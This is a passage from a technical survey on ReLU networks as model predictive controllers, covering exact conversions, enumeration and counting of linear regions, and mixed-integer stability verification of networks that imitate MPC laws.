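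The shallow network has to be wide. A law with four states requires maxima of up to five affine functions, and the more concrete of the two constructions sums 960 building blocks and a remainder to represent one such maximum. The blocks have alternating signs and must cancel exactly, so rounding the weights would leave small errors. An engineer may well find the narrow, deep version easier to use.

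All these constructions start from a function whose pieces are already known, so they do not help when the table is too large to compute. *AReN* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2019) avoids part of this problem. Its algorithm uses the system and the cost to choose an architecture for which exact weights are guaranteed to exist, without first solving the MPC problem, but it does not find those weights.

### One neuron per constraint

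There is also an exact conversion whose size does not depend on the number of regions. *Mapping back and forth between model predictive control and neural networks* (Drummond, Baldivieso-Monasterios and Valmorbida, 2024) derives it from the optimality conditions instead of the table.

For each constraint of the quadratic program, take its multiplier and its slack, the distance by which the plan stays inside the limit. Both are non-negative and at least one of them is zero. Let yᵢ be the multiplier minus the slack. Then ReLU(yᵢ) is the multiplier, because whenever the slack is positive yᵢ is negative and the ReLU returns zero. In the notation of the previous section, the optimality conditions become

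y = (I − GH⁻¹Gᵀ) ReLU(y) − (E + GH⁻¹F)x − e

and the optimal plan is

z = −H⁻¹Fx − H⁻¹Gᵀ ReLU(y)

This network has one neuron per constraint. All its weights come directly from the matrices of the MPC problem, so it needs no training. The first term of the plan is the unconstrained control law, and each active constraint adds a correction.

However, y appears on both sides of the first equation, so the neurons feed into one another in a loop. Evaluating this *implicit network* means solving an equation at every time step, which explicit MPC was meant to avoid. Drummond and colleagues therefore "unravel" the loop by starting from a guess for y, substituting it into the right-hand side, and repeating, with a correction term that speeds up convergence. Each repetition is one layer of an ordinary network. The result is exact only in the limit of infinitely many layers. Their example, with two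 states, one input and a horizon of ten, used 1,000 layers. They name conditions that would guarantee convergence but leave the choice of the correction term to future work, so the evidence that the iteration converges in this example is numerical.

### Recovering an optimisation problem from a network

Hempel, Goulart and Lygeros proved in 2013 that every continuous piecewise-affine function is a linear map of the unique solution of some parametric linear program, with at most two unknowns per output, as Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka restate the theorem. This seems to support the hope that, if every MPC law is a ReLU network, every ReLU network is also the solution of some MPC problem and comes with a cost function that proves stability.

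The proof uses the same split into convex parts. For the scalar law, the program is

minimise s + t

subject to s ≥ −0.8x, s ≥ −1, t ≥ −0.8x − 1, t ≥ 0

Minimising pushes s down to γ(x) and t down to η(x), and the action is u = s − t.

This program reproduces the law exactly, but its minimum cost cannot serve as a Lyapunov function. The cost is 0 at the target and −0.8 at x = 1, so it is not positive away from the target. From x = 1 the system moves to 0.4, where the cost is −0.32, so the cost rises as the system approaches the target. Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka's example has the same problem: its optimal value is 0 at x = 0 and −1.5 at x = 1.

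Adding |x| to both γ and η repairs the scalar program. The additions cancel in the action, leaving it unchanged, but the minimum cost grows by 2|x| and becomes a Lyapunov function for |x| below 5. However, |x| was already a Lyapunov function for this system, so the repair relies on one we already had.

No such recovery can work from the control law alone. If the same law is applied to a different system, x⁺ = 3x + u, the next state near the target is 2.2x, so the system is unstable, yet the law and the recovered program are unchanged. The cost function in a real MPC problem depends on the model's predictions, but the recovered program contains no model.

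Drummond and colleagues outline a recovery method that uses the model. They look for MPC cost matrices that satisfy one matrix inequality in each region where the input is not at its limit. But each region has its own quadratic function, and the outline does not ensure that the function's value decreases when the system crosses from one region into another. They also do not show that an MPC controller with these matrices would reproduce the network's actions.

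### What training produces

In practice, engineers rarely build the exact network. Karg and Lucia themselves consider approximation the more promising use of their approach.

Many different networks fit any finite sample of states. Karg and Lucia minimise the mean squared error, so a critical region that contains one sample in a thousand has little influence on the trained network. Their procedure does not ensure that the network's boundaries match the table's exactly.

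Suppose training gets every weight of the two-neuron network right except the constant in the first neuron, which comes out as 1.001 instead of 1. The right-hand boundary moves from 1.25 to 1.25125. In the middle region the action becomes 0.001 − 0.8x, so the system settles at about 0.0017 instead of 0. The network outputs 1.001 at every state to the left of −1.25, which exceeds the input limit.

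Larger networks show the same kind of error. Li and You trained one with 24 hidden neurons to imitate an MPC law with 115 critical regions, and proved that its action differs from the MPC action by at most about 0.0009 throughout an invariant set. They deliberately trained the network to stay slightly inside the input limits, which accounts for most of that bound. Their network for a twelve-state system outputs about 0.001 at the target, where the MPC action is exactly zero, and the system comes to rest slightly away from the target. A later section examines how much error a stability proof can tolerate.

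### Smooth activations

The equivalence depends on the activation function being piecewise linear. It therefore extends to variants such as the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope instead of zero slope on the inactive side, but not to smooth functions such as tanh.

A tanh network computes an analytic function, meaning one that equals its power series near every point. If an analytic function is affine on any open region, it is affine everywhere, so a tanh network cannot exactly equal −0.8x near the target and −1 further out. The natural candidate for the scalar system, u = −tanh(0.8x), has the right slope at the target, but it gives −0.76 instead of −1 at x = 1.25 and never reaches the limit.

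A tanh network has no activation regions to list. A piecewise-affine function can approximate it as closely as desired, and Drummond and colleagues start with such an approximation to recover a cost. But the approximation is a different controller, so a proof about it applies to the tanh network only if the proof also bounds the difference between the two controllers and accounts for it.

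## Can all the regions of a trained network be listed?

Listing the regions of a ReLU network is much like building an explicit MPC table by moving from each region to its neighbours. Vincent and Schwager (2022) note the similarity in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*. Their algorithm starts from one input, computes the region containing it, and then crosses that region's sides into the regions beyond.

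### Walking from region to region

The clipped controller for the cart illustrates each step. Its two hidden neurons compute ReLU(z + 1) and ReLU(z − 1), where z = −0.43p − 1.01v. The domain is the box where p and v each lie between −4 and 4.

1. Pick a starting state and evaluate the network. At p = 0 and v = 0, z is 0, so the first neuron is active and the second is not.
2. Write down one inequality per neuron. Here they are z ≥ −1 and z ≤ 1.
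3. Remove the redundant inequalities. Each one that remains belongs to a *facet*, one of the region's flat sides. Here both remain.
4. Cross each facet and work out the activation pattern on the other side. Crossing z = 1 switches on the second neuron.
5. Repeat from step 2 for every new pattern until there are none left.

In the region above z = 1, both neurons are active, so the inequalities are z ≥ −1 and z ≥ 1. The first is redundant. RPM detects this by using a linear program to compute the smallest z the other inequalities allow, which is 1, so z cannot reach −1 inside the region. If the algorithm crossed the redundant boundary anyway, it would reach the impossible pattern in which only the second neuron is active. The walk ends in the third region, which lies below z = −1.

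With several layers, step 4 needs more care. Switching one neuron changes the inputs of neurons in later layers, so the algorithm has to recompute their inequalities. A later neuron can also switch at the same facet. For example, a second-layer neuron that receives only the output of one first-layer neuron, with a positive weight and no constant, is active exactly when that first neuron is. Vincent and Schwager proved that a neuron can switch at a facet only if its boundary coincides with the facet or its weighted sum is zero throughout the region.

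Here too, a chain of neighbours connects any two regions, so the walk reaches them all. RPM needs to keep only the activation patterns in memory and can write finished regions to disk. It can also stop early. Vincent and Schwager tested whether networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions could give a particular unsafe advisory. RPM found unsafe inputs for two networks within 0.01 seconds. To show that two other networks were safe, it had to finish the walk, which took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as a method that computes the whole answer layer by layer.

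As with MPC tables, the slow part is removing redundant inequalities. In a network with 300 neurons, every region starts with 300 inequalities, but a quick test that first puts a box around the region can remove up to 90% of the redundant ones.

Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka avoid the walk by evaluating the network at many sample inputs and recording the formula that holds at each. This is simple to program and probably finds the large regions quickly. But each sample can find at most one new region, and the method doesn't show when the list is complete.

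### Layer by layer, in parallel

Yarbrough and colleagues' tool Hyperlyve instead walks through the regions layer by layer. It first lists the regions that the first hidden layer forms alone. Inside each of these, the boundaries of the second layer are straight, so the tool can walk through the smaller regions there without leaving the parent region. It repeats this down to the last layer. Regions with different parents never overlap, so many processor cores can work on different parents without keeping a shared record of visited regions.

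After crossing a facet, Hyperlyve solves one small linear program to find the largest ball that fits in the candidate region. If no ball fits, the tool discards the candidate. Otherwise, a standard geometry routine called Quickhull computes all the region's facets and corners together, so the tool doesn't have to test each inequality separately. Quickhull's worst-case computation rises steeply with the number of inputs, and Yarbrough and colleagues expect linear programs to become the better choice again in higher dimensions.

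They compared Hyperlyve with RPM and with Relucent, a tool from Gaines and Bi (2026), *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*. To their knowledge, only these three tools return the exact inequalities of every region. The tests ran on a 64-core AMD EPYC 7763 processor with up to 128 gigabytes of memory and a one-hour limit per run. Hyperlyve did not use a graphics processor.

| Network | Regions | Inputs | Hidden layers × neurons | Hyperlyve (s) | RPM (s) | Relucent (s) |
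|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 236 | 1 | 5 × 128 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 105.2 |
| TaxiNet | 280,217 | 2 | 7 layers, 1,064 in all | 77.6 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| Lorenz Lyapunov function | 8,222 | 3 | 2 × 24 | 4.8 | wrong result | 19.8 |
| Stanford Bunny | 31,168 | 3 | 3 × 16 | 5.2 | 97.2 | 71.5 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 39,835 | 5 | 6 × 50 | 8.0 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 |
| SIS6 Lyapunov function | 284 | 6 | 3 × 8 | 4.6 | wrong result | 3.0 |
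| LunarLander (reinforcement learning) | 734 | 8 | 2 × 64 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 36.5 |
| Rejoin (reinforcement learning) | 6,370,164 | 8 | 2 × 256 | 940.2 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |

Hyperlyve listed about 6,800 regions per second for the largest network and finished in under 16 minutes. The headline 150-fold speedup comes from the comparison with Relucent on ACAS Xu. Hyperlyve was 44 times faster than RPM on the same network, and much of that speedup could come from running in parallel on a 64-core machine. It isn't the fastest tool on the smallest networks, since it seems to take more than four seconds for any job.

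The benchmark omits the input domain for each network, which matters because a larger domain usually contains more regions. Vincent and Schwager do give the domain for their example, an aircraft that taxis by camera. They combined the controller, the camera and the aircraft's motion into one network with two inputs: the distance from the runway's centreline, up to 5 metres on either side, and the heading error, up to 15 degrees. RPM found 93,298 regions in 44 hours on a desktop computer with two Intel Xeon E5-2650 v3 processors. Their network also builds on TaxiNet but differs from the one in the table, so the two times can't be compared to calculate a speedup.

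### How many regions to expect

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron contributes one flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs. Add the lines one at a time, and suppose that no two are parallel and no three meet in a point. The m-th line crosses the m − 1 earlier ones, which cut it into m pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. So m lines give 1 + (1 + 2 + … + m) regions. The same argument for n inputs leads to

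C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m neurons. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, quote this as a basic result of combinatorics. For 50 neurons and two inputs it gives 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276 regions. For 50 neurons and eight inputs it gives about 655 million, of which C(50, 8) alone contributes 537 million. So giving a controller six more state variables, without a single extra neuron, can multiply the number of regions by half a million.

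These numbers apply to the whole input space. Each term C(m, i) counts the places where i boundaries cross, and in a bounded box only the crossings inside it add regions.

Depth raises the maximum much further, because a layer can fold its input. The function

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it ten times takes ten layers of two neurons and produces 1,024 linear pieces between 0 and 1. Twenty neurons in a single layer can produce at most 21. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved a general lower bound on this maximum. For a network with the shape of ACAS Xu in the table, it implies that some choice of weights gives at least 2 × 10³¹ regions. The trained network had 39,835 in the benchmark.

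Hanin and Rolnick's work explains a good part of this gap. They studied networks with random weights and proved that, in a large enough cube, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

(T × N)ⁿ / n!

Here N is the total number of neurons (at least n), and T is a constant that depends on how steeply the neurons respond to the input and how closely their constants cluster. The number of layers does not appear separately. To produce exponentially many regions, a neuron in a late layer has to switch on and off many times as the input moves along a line, as in the folded function above. Random weights rarely produce the very steep or carefully coordinated slopes this requires. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) shows that, at the start of training, the average number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

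The theorem allows T to grow during training, so whether this still holds afterwards is partly an experimental question. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the regions in flat two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count started near N²/2, which is 1,800 for three layers of 20 neurons, and changed little over 20 passes through the data. It also stayed close to its starting value when they used random data that the network could only memorise. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, reports that shallow networks had slightly more regions than deep ones in some of their experiments.

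Their rule of thumb for the average total is Nⁿ/n!. Applied to the benchmark networks, it gives the following.

| Network | Inputs n | Neurons N | Nⁿ/n! | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 640 | 640 | 236 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 566,000 | 280,217 |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 18,400 | 31,168 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 20 billion | 39,835 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 1.8 trillion | 734 |
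| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6,370,164 |

The rule is accurate to within a factor of three with up to three inputs, but its estimates are far too high with five or more. The limited domain is probably one reason. With eight inputs, nearly all of the formula's total comes from points where eight boundaries cross, and a small box may contain very few of them.

The last two rows suggest that the number of regions is hard to predict for a particular controller. Both networks have eight inputs and two hidden layers, but Rejoin has four times as many neurons and almost 8,700 times as many regions. Vincent and Schwager write that nobody has shown a way to estimate the number accurately without listing the regions.

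### Is there a shortcut for counting?

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, asked how hard it is to count regions by any method. They first had to decide what to count, because they found six different definitions of a region in the literature. One of their examples is a six-neuron network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)).

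| Definition | What counts as one region | Count in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | all inputs with the same activation pattern, even if they form only a line or a point | 7 |
| Proper activation region | the same, but only if the set is full-dimensional | 5 |
| Convex region | one piece of the smallest possible division into polyhedra with one formula each | 4 |
| Open connected region | a largest possible connected open set with one formula | 3 |
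| Closed connected region | the same for closed sets, which may continue along a thin slice of another region | 3 |
| Affine region | all inputs that share a formula, connected or not | 3 |

The function has three formulas: 0, −x and −y. The formula −y holds on a non-convex area that two polyhedra could cover, but the network divides this area into three full-dimensional activation regions. Two more activation patterns occur only on the line y = 0. For any network, the counts never increase from one row of the table to the next.

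RPM and Relucent list proper activation regions. Yarbrough and colleagues formally define a region as open and connected, but Hyperlyve distinguishes regions by their activation patterns, so it can list several regions with the same formula. This doesn't invalidate a proof that checks every piece, but it matters when comparing region counts from different papers.

For one hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues showed that a computer can quickly decide whether a network has more than one region. Counting the regions of such a network exactly is *#P-hard* under all six definitions, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The simple formula for m neurons and n inputs doesn't apply to the hard cases, because it requires boundaries in general position, with no unusual coincidences, and the hard cases have many boundaries passing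 through one point.

With two hidden layers, it is already NP-hard to decide whether the network's function has more than one linear piece. The proof converts a logical formula into a network. If no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the network outputs zero everywhere. Otherwise its output has a small bump around each satisfying assignment, so deciding whether the output is zero everywhere also decides whether the formula can be satisfied. With three hidden layers, even estimating the number of linear pieces to within a factor of 2ⁿ is NP-hard.

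The same construction is relevant to checking exact conversions between MPC tables and networks. Deciding whether two networks compute the same function is easy if both have one hidden layer, but coNP-complete if they have two or more. Unless P = NP, no fast method can confirm in every case that a trained network equals the exact network built from an MPC table.

These results are about the worst case, and the hard networks encode logic puzzles. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that trained networks, which tend to have fewer regions, might allow faster algorithms. A short list need not take long to produce, because the work per region in RPM is moderate. The practical difficulty is not knowing in advance how long the list will be. For proper activation regions, only exact counting has been proved hard, so there might still be a fast way to estimate the number well. Until someone finds one,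 the sensible approach is to run the enumeration with a time limit and see whether it finishes.

### When boundaries coincide

A walk finds every region only if it finds every neighbour. Several early algorithms for explicit MPC took a small step across each facet and computed the critical region at that point. Spjøtvold, Kerrigan and colleagues, in *The Facet-to-Facet Property of Solutions to Convex Parametric Quadratic Programs*, showed that this can fail because a facet may have two critical regions on its far side. The step finds only one of them. If the walk doesn't reach the other from elsewhere, the device has no entry for some states that have a solution.

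The example from Spjøtvold and colleagues has three unknowns, six constraints and two parameters. It produces twelve critical regions, four of which have more than one neighbour along a single facet. This happens around a short line segment on which all six constraints are active at once. They confirmed the solution analytically, so rounding is not the cause. They also varied the constants of three constraints over a range, and some regions still had more than one neighbour along a facet.

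Their repair applies only at facets where the simple rules for finding a neighbour fail. There, the algorithm searches a thin slab just beyond the facet with the slower 2002 method of Bemporad and colleagues, which does not depend on matching facets, and keeps all the regions it finds. The slab must be thick enough to avoid numerical problems but thin enough not to waste time. *A High-Performant Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programming Solver* (2024) describes a solver that moves between active sets without using facets. The solver also passes through critical regions that have no volume, such as the line segment in the example, because a chain that includes them always connects any two full-dimensional regions. *Partially-Supervised Neural Network Model For Quadratic Multiparametric Programming* (2025) notes that missed regions are still a known weakness of the older geometric methods.

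Activation regions avoid this problem because every facet inside the domain has exactly one region beyond it. Each neuron's weighted sum is continuous, so a boundary that reaches a facet from one side continues from the same place on the other. The difficulty for networks is finding the neighboring region's activation pattern when several boundaries coincide or cross at one point.

Most enumeration tools assume that region boundaries are in general position, meaning that at most n of them meet at any point of an n-dimensional space. A network that serves as a Lyapunov function must be zero at the target and positive all around it, so the target must be a corner of its regions. Yarbrough and colleagues also set all constants in the first layer to zero, so every first-layer boundary passes through the target. In their Lorenz network, 24 planes meet at a single point in three dimensions. RPM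 returned wrong results for both Lyapunov functions in the benchmark, and Yarbrough and colleagues attribute the errors to these crossings.

Such crossings shorten the list. Eight lines in general position cut the plane into 37 regions, but eight lines through one point cut it into only sixteen. The eight-neuron illustration in the first section also has sixteen regions.

When the boundaries of several neurons coincide on a facet, Hyperlyve switches all of those neurons at once. It then uses the largest-ball test to discard candidate regions that are empty or completely flat. That test has a numerical tolerance, so it would also discard a real region thinner than the tolerance. The proof that Hyperlyve finds every region does not account for this.

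A second program could check a finished list without repeating the search. For every facet not on the edge of the domain, it would confirm that the region on the other side is also in the list. If it always is, the list is complete, because if any regions were missing, at least one would share a facet with a listed region. The check is harder for an MPC table, where several regions can border the same facet and the program has to confirm that together they cover all of it.

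### Can a person review the list?

Suppose an engineer needs one minute to read a row and decide whether its action makes sense. Reviewing an explicit MPC table with 213 regions, like the example from Tøndel and colleagues, would take three and a half hours. Reviewing a table of the ACAS Xu network's regions would take 83 eight-hour days, TaxiNet's more than two and a half years, and Rejoin's about 60 years.

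A minute is also optimistic for Rejoin. Its regions have eight inputs, and Yarbrough and colleagues cite a bound of 2n on the average number of facets, which is sixteen here. At sixteen facets, each row holds roughly 150 numbers, and the full list nearly a billion. Listing the regions makes every formula explicit, but the list is about 14,000 times larger than the network's two hidden layers, which contain about 68,000 weights and constants.

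Merging rows helps with MPC tables, where many critical regions share the same first action. It would probably help much less with a trained network, because Hanin and Rolnick proved that, apart from exceptional choices of weights, the formula differs between most activation regions.

For networks of this size, a program has to read the list, and a person can review the program's queries and results. Vincent and Schwager did this with the taxiing aircraft. For each of the 93,298 regions, they solved a small system of equations to find any state at which the aircraft's position and heading would stay constant. They found three such states, two of them stable. An engineer could examine all three individually, and would want to know why the aircraft can settle in two places when the controller is meant to bring it to the centreline.

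## Does a network that imitates MPC inherit its stability proof?

An imitation network applies the MPC action plus an approximation error, so the system behaves as it would under the MPC law with a disturbance at the input. If the MPC stability proof allows for a disturbance of that size, much of the proof carries over. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, turned this idea into two conditions that a computer can check for a linear system and a ReLU network.

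### The error as a disturbance

Let e(x) = u_NN(x) − u_MPC(x) be the approximation error. For a linear model x⁺ = Ax + Bu, the network gives

x⁺ = Ax + Bu_MPC(x) + Be(x)

The first two terms lead to the state that the MPC proof predicts, and the third shifts the system away from it.

Let V be the minimum MPC cost. Under the MPC law, V shrinks to at most γV(x) in one step, for some γ below 1. The shift Be(x) can raise V again by at most L times its length, where L is the steepest slope of V. So

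V(x⁺) ≤ γV(x) + L‖Be(x)‖

Suppose the error never exceeds ē, and let sē be the largest shift it can cause. Far from the target, V is large and its guaranteed fall of (1 − γ)V outweighs a rise of Lsē. Close to the target the rise can win, so the argument brings the system only into the neighbourhood where V is at most

b = Lsē / (1 − γ)

The neighbourhood must fit inside the set where the proof holds. Let c be the largest value such that every state with V ≤ c respects the state limits. Requiring b < c gives the first condition:

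ē < (1 − γ)c / (Ls)

In the published version, a number ρ just below 1 replaces the 1. A smaller ρ guarantees faster convergence but tolerates less error.

For the scalar system x⁺ = 1.2x + u, we can use V = |x|, so L and s are both 1. Among states within a distance c of the target, where c is at least 1.25, V shrinks least at distance c, where each step multiplies it by γ = 1.2 − 1/c. The condition becomes ē < 1 − 0.2c. With errors up to 0.05, it covers all starting states within 4.75 of the target.

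That limit is exact. If the network outputs −0.95 instead of −1 at large x, a state of 4.75 stays there and larger states grow, so the region of attraction shrinks from 5 to 4.75. Near the target, the worst case is a constant bias. If the network always adds 0.05 to the control input, the next state is 0.4x + 0.05, and the system comes to rest at 0.05/0.6 = 0.083.

The formula for b is less precise. For starting states up to 4, γ is 0.95 and b is 1, twelve times the true distance, because a single value of γ has to cover the whole set. Once the system is within 1 of the target, γ falls to 0.4, and applying the same argument again gives a b of 0.083.

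A finite ē exists if the network and the MPC law are continuous on a bounded set. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) uses this fact for the error over a whole planned sequence. But a proof requires the value of ē, or at least a small enough upper bound on it.

### Why the slope of the error matters

Suppose a network outputs zero whenever |x| is at most 0.0625, and is 0.05 too weak between there and the input limit. Its error never exceeds 0.05, and its action at the target is exactly right. But the target is an unstable equilibrium, because any nonzero x in this dead zone grows by 20% per step. x then settles at 0.083 or −0.083, depending on the side it started from.

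In the dead zone, the error grows by 0.8 for every unit of x and so cancels the MPC law completely. The second condition rules this out by limiting the *Lipschitz constant* of the error, the largest ratio between the change in e and the distance between two states. Call it L_e. If e is zero at the target, then |e(x)| is at most L_e|x|, and in the scalar example

|x⁺| ≤ (0.4 + L_e)|x|

The system converges to the target if L_e is below 0.6. With several states, the MPC law near the target is a linear law u = Kx, and the powers of the matrix A + BK shrink at least as fast as some ςλᵏ with λ below 1. Fabiani and Goulart require

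L_e < −λ ln λ / (s′ς)

where s′ again accounts for B. For the scalar system this gives 0.37 instead of 0.6, because the proof replaces a factor of the form 1 + a with the larger eᵃ.

Together, the two conditions imply convergence to the target from every state with V ≤ c. The first ensures that the system reaches the neighbourhood V ≤ b. If the linear law respects all limits there, the second ensures that the system converges to the target from there.

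The published proof requires e to be zero at the target, but the theorem does not list this among its conditions. A constant bias of 0.05 has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so it passes the slope test, yet the system settles at 0.083 rather than at the target. Trained networks seldom output exactly the right action at the target. Subtracting the network's output at the target from all its outputs fixes this without changing the slopes, and raises the worst-case error by at most the amount subtracted.

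### Finding the worst error without a list of regions

Sampling states gives only a lower bound on ē, and there may be too many regions to list. Fabiani and Goulart instead encode both controllers in one mixed-integer program, with the state as a decision variable.

Take one neuron with weighted sum v and output q, and suppose v always lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound h. Let δ be a switch that is 0 or 1. The neuron's behaviour is equivalent to four linear inequalities:

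q ≥ 0

q ≥ v

q ≤ hδ

q ≤ v − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force q = v. If δ = 0, the first and third force q = 0. In each case, the remaining inequalities ensure that v has the right sign.

The MPC optimality conditions fit the same pattern. For each constraint, a switch σᵢ and a sufficiently large constant M ensure that either the multiplier λᵢ or the slack rᵢ is zero:

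0 ≤ λᵢ ≤ Mσᵢ

0 ≤ rᵢ ≤ M(1 − σᵢ)

The other optimality conditions are already linear. For any given state, only the optimal plan satisfies all the optimality conditions, so the program contains the exact MPC action without a table.

The solver then maximises u_NN − u_MPC over all states, plans, multipliers and switches, and does the same for u_MPC − u_NN. The larger of the two maxima is ē. For the two-neuron network whose first constant was 1.001, the program has four switches, two for the neurons and two for the input limits, and gives ē = 0.001.

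Solvers use *branch and bound* to avoid trying every combination of switch settings. They fix a few switches and let the others take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Its optimum is an upper bound on the error in that branch. If this bound is smaller than an error already found elsewhere, the solver discards the branch and all the regions in it. Loose values of l, h and M make the bounds too weak to discard many branches. For a stability proof, the solver can stop early, once the upper bound for all remaining branches falls below the tolerated error.

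To compute the slope of the error, the program also includes, for each axis, a copy of the state x moved one unit along that axis. All copies keep the same switches as x. Subtracting the action at x from the action at each copy gives one column of the MPC formula's gain in that region. The network's gain is a product of weight matrices and switches, which further linear inequalities can express. The encoding requires the active constraints to be independent at every state and the network's boundaries to be in general position. The second condition holds for almost all weights.

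To test their program, Fabiani and Goulart computed the largest gain of each of seven MPC laws from the literature. For a law with 729 regions, the program took about 8 seconds, while building the table took 118. It was slower than building the table for only one law, which had 27 regions.

### Six systems of oscillating masses

The main experiments use chains of two to four masses, joined to each other and to walls by springs and dampers. These systems have four to eight states and up to three inputs, each limited to between −1 and 1. The MPC horizon is five steps. Fabiani and Goulart trained each network on 20,000 samples and ran the programs on a laptop with the commercial solver Gurobi. They stopped each explicit MPC computation after an hour.

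| Case | MPC regions | Neurons | Worst error | Error allowed | Time (s) | Slope of error | Slope allowed | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,235 | 41 | 0.002 | 1.52 | 13 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 8 |
| B | 9,161 | 42 | 0.007 | 1.78 | 225 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 1 |
| C | not finished | 73 | 0.283 | 1.00 | 1,179 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 278 |
| D | not finished | 62 | 0.009 | 0.72 | 825 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 43 |
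| E | not finished | 62 | 0.007 | 0.71 | 1,083 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 36 |
| F | not finished | 63 | 0.031 | 0.47 | 2,126 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1,371 |

Explicit MPC finished in two of the six cases, after 122 and 810 seconds. All six networks met the error condition, and all but C and F met the slope condition. The slopes in the table apply to the small neighbourhood that the error condition guarantees. The slope condition is harder to meet over the whole set where the linear law respects the limits, and the program can take much longer there.

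The computing time depends strongly on the number of inputs. Adding a second input raised the time for the error program from 13 seconds in case A to 225 seconds in case B. Case F has the same number of states as case E but one more input, and its slope program took 38 times as long, though F's network also has a third hidden layer, which probably accounts for some of the increase. The number of states matters less. Cases D and E have different numbers of states but the same numbers of inputs and neurons, and their error programs took 825 and 1,083 seconds.

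The wide error margins are less impressive than they look, because masses on springs and dampers come to rest without any control. In cases A and B, the allowed error is larger than the strongest possible input, so even a network that always outputs zero would meet the first condition, though its guarantee would be much weaker. The size of the final neighbourhood is determined by b/c, the ratio of the worst error to the allowed error, which is 0.13% for the trained network in case A and 28% in case C.

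The right-hand sides of the conditions are also less certain than the left-hand sides. The solver finds the worst error exactly, up to its numerical tolerance, but Fabiani and Goulart estimated c and the steepest slope of V numerically, and a wrong estimate could allow too large an error. A full proof would need guaranteed bounds on these numbers too.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so networks C and F may well be stable. Over 1,000 simulated starting states, their average cost exceeded that of MPC by only about one part in 100,000. Li and You have since derived a sharper bound, which a later section covers. When a network fails the error condition, the solver returns the state with the worst error, which the engineer can add to the training data before trying again.

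### Building the margin into the MPC law

An engineer can also choose the tolerated error first. *Robust MPC* plans with limits tighter than the real ones, so the system stays within the real limits when a disturbance of a chosen size acts on it. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) uses this approach in a general scheme that compares a control policy that needs little computation with one that needs more but whose stability is already proven.

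Their case study is a DC-DC power converter, which changes one voltage into another. Its states are a current and a voltage, and its input is the duty cycle, the fraction of time a switch is on. They designed a robust MPC law that tolerates input errors up to 0.1, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on 5,000 samples of it. The network's worst error was 0.073, below the tolerated 0.1, so it respects the limits and brings the converter close to its target from every state where the robust MPC problem has a solution. Near the target, the scheme can switch to a linear law that is known to converge.

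With the tighter limits, Schwan and colleagues had to double the horizon from 10 to 20 steps to get a bigger set of starting states. Tightening can also remove much of the allowed state range when disturbances build up over the prediction. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, give the example of a drone that moves vertically, with a thrust between −30 and 30 newtons and a tolerated error of 3 newtons. By the end of a 30-step horizon, the tightening has removed about 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the velocity range.

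### Checking the decrease directly

The size of the error is a crude measure because some errors are harmless. Suppose a network for the scalar system outputs −1.2x, clipped at the input limits. The system reaches the target in one step from any state within 0.83 of it, and from further away the network applies the largest input allowed. The system converges from every state with |x| below 5, which is the largest range any controller can achieve. But the network differs from the MPC law by up to 0.33, so the error condition covers only starting states within 3.33 of the target and guarantees only that the system ends up within 0.56 of it.

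Schwan and colleagues avoid this by searching for a state at which the MPC cost fails to decrease under the network's action. If there is none, the MPC cost is a Lyapunov function for the system under the network's control too. This search is harder than finding the worst error because computing the cost at the next state requires solving another optimisation problem. They replace that inner problem with its optimality conditions, again using switches. The objective then subtracts one quadratic cost from another, so it is no longer convex, and the solver has to divide up the state space as well as the switch settings.

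A variant of the test uses the shifted input sequence from the MPC proof. Take the best plan that begins with the network's action, and compare its cost with the minimum cost. Applying the first step saves one stage cost, so

V(x₁) ≤ V(x) + extra cost − stage cost

The MPC cost falls whenever the extra cost from the network's error is smaller than the stage cost. In the scalar example with a one-step horizon, the best action at x = 1 is −0.8. A network that outputs −0.95 incurs an extra cost of 0.07, while the stage cost is 1.94, so the MPC cost still falls.

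Schwan and colleagues applied both tests to a second converter network, which imitates an ordinary MPC law without a robust margin. Its worst error was 0.24, on an input that runs from 0 to 1, and both tests still proved it stable. The tests don't directly show which states it converges from. A guaranteed inner estimate of the region of attraction was very small, while the outer estimate was somewhat smaller than the set that MPC covers. Schwan and colleagues also ran this controller on a real converter with an inexpensive 80 MHz microcontroller. Each evaluation took at most 27.5 of the 100 microseconds available, and the converter settled in 2.33 milliseconds.

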